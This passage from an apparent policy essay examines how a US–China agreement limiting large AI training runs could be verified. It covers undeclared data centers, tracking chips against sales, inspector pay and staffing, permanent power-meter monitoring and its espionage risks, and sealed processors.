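The last three layers need little new technology and could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the first three until research advances considerably. Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced chips with confidential computing, which can also let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. The working paper gives reasons to think skilled attackers could break the current versions.

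Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", but that is doubtful for whistleblowing and interviews, because a government that intimidates engineers weakens both. The working paper also points out that a cheat will attack whichever check is weakest. Excellent meters at the campus would not help if the developer could move its forbidden run to an undeclared site. Even a complete set of layers would cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

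In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data center computations but could do so after five years of serious effort, or by about 2030 if the work had begun when they wrote. One scheme they describe would put single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and build one center that both sides had verified. They expected verification of weapons that use AI to remain limited even after five years. The promise that Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in military decisions, would be harder to verify than a limit on training.

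### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, so visiting the campus could not prove that the developer had no second one. Large sites are hard to hide, though. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with about 10,000 H100-class chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart were more cautious, suggesting that searching for buildings might work at 50,000. Satellite images can show power lines and cooling equipment, but it is hard to tell an AI data center from an ordinary one in them. Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting aluminum smelters, which draw comparable amounts of power, to make sure that nobody has converted one into a data center.

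A run of 10^26 operations takes 10,000 accelerators nearly a year, so any single site that could break a limit of that size within a year would probably be large enough for agencies to find. With a limit of 10^24, a hidden site of 1,000 accelerators could reach the limit in only five weeks. Several small sites might also share one run, if training over slow links improves.

For these reasons both groups would track the chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so it is practical to check sales against declarations. If manufacturers had sold a million accelerators and the declared sites held 970,000, inspectors would have good reason to investigate, because the missing 30,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under four months.

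The comparison works best for chips that have not been made yet. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100-class chips into China. Even 100,000 chips would fill the hypothetical campus, and the range is too wide to tell whether anyone was hiding a large site.

To account for existing chips, the MIRI draft would make governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips but might have to move them into monitored buildings, and every later move would need 14 days' notice and approval. Scher and colleagues cite the CWC Implementation Act as a precedent for imposing a treaty's duties on private industry. The act supports that principle but not their timetable, because their draft allows 120 days for the first register and Congress took far longer than that just to pass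 the act.

The MIRI draft also borrows the challenge inspection from the chemical treaty and shortens the deadline for access to 24 hours. But the draft's governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve each inspection unanimously. China could therefore veto an inspection in China, whereas under the chemical treaty no single member can block one.

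Public information can supply leads without anyone's permission. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 IAEA tools for use on AI and discussed three in detail. She rated a public database of news, patents and shipping records as highly feasible. It would be modeled on an IAEA system that collects such items twice a day for analysts to confirm or discard. She rated voluntary company reports medium and itemized hardware lists low, because the lists would need a central body with the power to demand them.

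These ratings measure how easily someone could start using a tool. The easiest, a database, would establish the least, because it might draw attention to a suspicious building but could not show what was inside. Krawec may also be too pessimistic about hardware lists. Under a US–Chinese agreement, each government could collect its own companies' lists, as BIS does for chemicals, without a new world organization.

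### Who would do the inspecting

A technician with a scanner can count accelerators, but judging whether a training record is genuine takes someone who has run large training jobs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. These figures are rough and come from a two-day research workshop, but the gap would remain wide even if they were far off. Ten engineers at $1 million each would cost as much as the full campus earns in 50 hours. The harder problem is probably that an international organization cannot easily pay a few of its staff ten times as much as the rest.

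The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, and according to the Uppsala study it already loses expertise as a result. The same rule at an AI inspectorate would also create a conflict of interest, because inspectors would know that their next job was likely to be at a company they had inspected.

An agreement between two countries could avoid an international pay scale by using the countries' own inspectors. Bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time in the Uppsala group's data, which cover 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. The United States could lend engineers from its national laboratories, or perhaps from companies, though China would object to an inspector who would return to a competing company.

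Inspection procedures would become outdated faster than staff. The chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months. A better method of training over slow links could make the 128-chip pods useless before the next annual visit. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

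### Visits or permanent monitoring

Yearly inspections suit a plant that makes the same chemical all year, but an AI developer could start and finish a large training run between visits. Sensors that recorded all year would cover that period and give inspectors the independent readings they need to test the developer's logs.

International inspectorates already monitor sites remotely, and in the Uppsala data they do so eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom governments send to each other. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. US law also provides for permanent inspection of some private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors on site. But those inspectors work for the US government, and a business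 that accepts them might still refuse Chinese inspectors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on monitoring, and an anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection. No government would have to accuse another, which would get around the reluctance that has left challenge inspections unused. But anomalies would be hard to define. A developer that doubled its experiments before a product launch would also look suspicious, and each false alarm would bring in foreign inspectors.

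The main objection to permanent monitoring is espionage. Visitors see the campus for four days, but a power meter that reported every minute would reveal nearly as much about the developer's product plans as the developer's own logs. A network tap is a greater risk because it copies the traffic between chips, which a thief might use to reconstruct the model's weights. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

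A sealed processor could compare the readings with the declaration inside the data center and send out only a yes or a no, so the readings would never leave the building. Both governments would have to trust the processor, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the design and scanning finished chips to confirm that they match it, but reliable matching is still a research problem.

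The MIRI draft would also allow devices that switch chips off remotely when inspectors cannot verify compliance. The cloud company would probably oppose these devices more strongly than any sensor, because a hacker who took control of them could shut down the hospital group's servers along with the developer's.

A more modest system could start with ordinary power meters. Each hall's meter would send the inspecting body a weekly total, and detailed readings would stay on site in a sealed store that inspectors opened only during a visit. The operator already measures power to run the building, so the added cost would be small. But inspectors would have to install or test the meters themselves, because a government helping a developer cheat could arrange for false readings.
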